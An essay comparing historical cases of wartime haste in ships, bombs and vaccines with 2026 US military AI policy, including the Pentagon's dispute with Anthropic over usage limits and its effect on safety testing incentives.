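### Ships that cracked in the cold

The United States built 2,710 Liberty ships, a simple type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. The first took 244 days to build, but shipyards eventually averaged about six weeks per ship. They saved much of the time by welding the hulls instead of riveting them. In cold water the steel could become brittle, and a crack that began at the square corner of a hatch could run across a welded hull. In a riveted ship, the seam between two plates might have stopped it.

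A board of investigation set up by the Secretary of the Navy reported in 1946 on 4,694 welded merchant ships, more than half of them Liberty ships. It found fractures in 970, or about one in five. The fractures destroyed eight ships and killed 26 people.

Stephen Roskill's official British history, *The War at Sea*, records 1,664 merchant ships lost to the enemy in 1942. American yards completed about three Liberty ships every two days on average, so stopping them for a week would have meant about ten fewer ships, more than fractures destroyed in the whole war. Building quickly was almost certainly right. Engineers also dealt with much of the problem without stopping production, by rounding the hatch corners and riveting straps to the hulls to stop cracks from spreading.

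But nobody had made this comparison beforehand, because few engineers understood how brittle the steel could become. The shipbuilders took a risk that happened to be worth taking. The pressure for speed also affected quality directly. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) found that a small part of the yards' productivity gains came at the expense of quality.

Other people in the same industry were dishonest. In March 1943 a Senate committee led by Harry Truman heard that workers at a subsidiary of US Steel had faked the results of tests on steel plate. No commander had decided to accept substandard steel to get more ships, and the navy could not weigh a risk that its supplier was hiding. The hearings were public, so outside scrutiny continued during the war.

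### The chance of burning the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and physicists checked the question again before the first test in July 1945. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946) sets out the reasoning by comparing the energy the reaction would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always at least about 1.6 times the gains, and they came that close only at temperatures the bombs of the time could not reach.

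Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had been any real chance. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive, three in a million would have meant 6,900 deaths on average, not counting future generations. A wartime leader might accept that to shorten the war, but almost none of the people at risk knew that anyone was considering the question.

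This was a reasoned risk, because the physicists did the calculation first and a bad answer could have stopped them. But secret calculations are dangerous because few people can correct them. In 1954 scientists from the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. They had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the true figure was 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

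The atomic bomb project did not slow down after losing a rival either. Many of its physicists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the first test.

### A vaccine that gave soldiers hepatitis

The American military worried that its troops would catch yellow fever in the tropics, or that an enemy would spread it deliberately. The Rockefeller Foundation made millions of doses of vaccine and gave them to the armed forces free. Its New York laboratory added human blood serum to keep the vaccine stable, and some of that serum carried hepatitis B.

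About 50,000 US soldiers fell ill with hepatitis after being vaccinated in 1942, and the War Department had counted 62 deaths by July. In *A Serologic Follow-up of the 1942 Epidemic of Post-Vaccination Hepatitis in the United States Army*, Seeff and colleagues (1987) tested veterans' blood more than 40 years later and estimated that the vaccine might have infected 330,000 people, most of whom never became noticeably ill.

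Vaccinating troops quickly was reasonable, but the vaccine did not need serum. The foundation's researchers in Brazil had already linked serum to outbreaks of jaundice and had stopped using it by 1940. The US Public Health Service was also developing a serum-free vaccine, and the Army switched to it in April 1942. Using serum therefore probably saved little time, and keeping it looks more like neglect of a warning than a wartime necessity.

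The foundation had no competitor and made no profit from the vaccine. Soldiers could not easily refuse the injection, go to another supplier or sue the government. But the Army had a strong reason of its own to stop the harm, because tens of thousands of its men were in hospital. It changed vaccines within weeks of recognising the outbreak.

### Nine vaccine makers that promised to wait

The Covid-19 pandemic put vaccine makers under similar pressure, and they were much more careful. On 8 September 2020, nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised not to seek approval or emergency authorisation until a large final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. President Trump had been suggesting that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November.

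That month, Pew Research Center found that 77% of Americans thought the government was likely to approve a vaccine before anyone fully understood whether it was safe and effective. Only 51% said they would definitely or probably get vaccinated, down from 72% in May. That was a drop of about 54 million adults, so companies that seemed hasty risked losing customers as well as their reputations.

The companies probably gave up little by making the pledge, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already expected a large trial. In October the FDA added that at least half of the participants should have been followed for two months after their last dose, which made authorisation before the election practically impossible. It authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, when more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid. Public distrust therefore helped to protect the testing, even though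 people died because of the delay. However, a vaccine that people refused would have saved fewer lives.

Companies developing Covid-19 vaccines saved time by overlapping trial stages that normally follow one another and by manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The American government paid for much of this. If a vaccine had failed, taxpayers would have lost money on useless doses, but nobody would have received them outside a trial. The companies still ran large trials with comparison groups, enrolling about 44,000 people in Pfizer's and 30,000 in Moderna's, and independent boards watched for harm. But the follow-up before the first general use was shorter than the six months or so normally required for a full licence.

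They also paused trials when a possible safety problem appeared. AstraZeneca halted its trials in early September after a participant developed an unexplained neurological illness. The FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October, nearly seven weeks, while Pfizer and Moderna continued theirs.

Fear of lawsuits explains very little of this care. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, the government had protected the makers of Covid vaccines from almost all injury claims, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without such protection, some companies might not have supplied a vaccine. In 1976 insurers refused to cover a new swine flu vaccine, and manufacturers would not sell it until Congress made the government the defendant in any lawsuits. The feared epidemic never came, and officials stopped the vaccination campaign after more than 40 million vaccinations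 because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare form of paralysis.

So a waiver doesn't necessarily make companies reckless if regulators can still reject the product and people can still refuse to use it. Russia approved its own Covid vaccine in August 2020, before the large final trial. It faced the same emergency and a similar race for prestige, but nobody outside the government could make it wait.

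AI companies could save time in the same way, without weakening their tests, by preparing servers and signing up customers while the tests continue. But this would not help against a rival that released its model immediately, and no American regulator can tell an AI company to wait, as the FDA told AstraZeneca.

### The Pentagon's instruction to accept imperfect alignment

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum on 9 January. The memorandum orders officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

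Unlike the calculation about the atmosphere, the strategy gives no estimate of either risk. The judgement could be right for a model that drafts supply orders and wrong for one that helps choose targets, but the instruction covers both. One of the strategy's projects covers everything from planning campaigns to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that ends in an attack.

The memorandum also tells officials to remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. Officials could read this as an order to speed up tests or to do fewer of them. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

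The military wants to be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This deadline does not shorten a developer's own tests, because the 30 days begin at release. But if the military spent six weeks on its own checks, it would miss the deadline by 12 days.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. This criticism is only partly fair, because the memorandum also calls for measures of how AI affects missions. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that daily users of the military's main AI platform rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. The Navy's strategy takes the same position on speed and alignment.

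### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memorandum also ordered officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every AI contract, which Anthropic would not accept. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its model, Claude, without the restrictions.

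Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it. The administration dropped the threat of compulsion and chose the supply chain label and a government-wide ban, according to Lawfare, a legal website. It had less need to compel anyone because, as Axios reported, OpenAI announced within hours a deal to supply models for classified networks. The government would have had more reason to force a company with no rivals to cooperate, since it would have been harder to replace, so competition may have spared Anthropic from compulsion even though it weakened the effect of its refusal.

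Customers seem to have rewarded the refusal. Axios noted that Claude rose to the top of Apple's app download charts in the following days. But Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case concerned the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Pentagon therefore did not have to show hostile intent in the second case.

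War also made the judges in Washington more reluctant to intervene. In April, when the United States was fighting Iran, they refused to suspend the designation during the case but agreed to hear it quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial management of military supplies "during an active military conflict".

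In the America First Policy Institute's response to the August ruling, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin underestimated the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a serious point, because a commander cannot rely on a system if its maker may object halfway through an operation. But Lin found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military had deployed it, and the company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

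Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

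For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Vincent (2026) described a hurried switch to other models in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, still called Anthropic a supply chain risk in a November interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

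Yet other officials want Anthropic's help with security. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic has opened its Mythos 5.2 model to approved cybersecurity teams in the US public sector. Some participants in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, though Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed.

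### Limits on use are not safety tests

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about what the military could do with Claude, not how long Anthropic should test it. A company could test a model thoroughly and then allow any lawful use, or ban autonomous weapons and barely test the model. Anthropic's refusal is therefore poor evidence about whether war makes developers skip tests.

The commercial version of Claude has safety training, monitoring that can sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On the military version, the monitoring could not block anything and Anthropic could not see its results. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

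Limits on use are still connected to testing. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's training and tests had not shown Claude to be safe for either use. Such a limit works like a medicine label that says who should not take the drug. A government that overrides the label leaves the trial intact but uses the product where the trial gave no assurance of safety.

The September ruling could affect safety training more directly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing some tasks. The judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but thought its motives did not matter. If training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make its maker a supply chain risk, a company that wants military contracts has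 a reason to do less of it. That incentive depends on the Pentagon applying the ruling that broadly, which it has not done to every developer.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes terms that allow "all lawful purposes", though OpenAI says they rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI runs the models on cloud servers with its own safeguards and does not supply versions without safety training, which it says lets it check for itself that the military respects these limits. In that respect, the agreement offers more practical control than Anthropic's contract did. Critics quoted by Axios thought it still left broad room for military use, including surveillance.

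Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. OpenAI separately supports federal testing of advanced models, so a company can take a position on either issue without taking one on the other.

### Rivalry with China as war without fighting

American officials already describe competition with China in the language of war. The January memorandum calls military AI a "race" and refers to a "wartime footing". So far, though, the rivalry has mainly made delay seem more harmful. Anthropic's military agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, a tiny sum for a company with a stock market value of almost $2 trillion in November. Private customers still matter far more. People and states can also still sue. In November, California's attorney general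 sued OpenAI over its testing practices.

National security concerns can even slow a release, because officials who want AI quickly can still stop a particular model if it frightens them. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) describes how the administration restricted an Anthropic model in June after it had come out, probably under an export law. The digital rights group EFF thinks the government was unfairly singling out one company.

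The Cold War shows that rivalry could do much more damage to safety, even without any fighting. At Hanford in Washington State, contractors secretly made plutonium for the government. They normally let used reactor fuel cool for about 90 days before processing it, so that most of its radioactive iodine would decay. In December 1949 they processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, for a secret experiment in detecting Soviet plutonium production. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so the fuel contained roughly 600 times as much as usual. The plant released several thousand curies of it, hundreds of times the amount that escaped from Three Mile Island. People living downwind did not find out until 1986.

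Secrecy and a single powerful buyer were enough to prevent the objections that neighbours would surely have raised to that experiment. No battle depended on it, and no competitor was about to take the plant's customer. AI developers could end up closer to this position if governments bought most of their output and classified the test results.

Rivalry also makes the harm from delay harder to check than war does. The hospital in the example could count its deaths each week, but nobody can count the harm from being six weeks behind China. Even a rival's strength can be hard to estimate. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. By September, with better satellite photographs, it had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.
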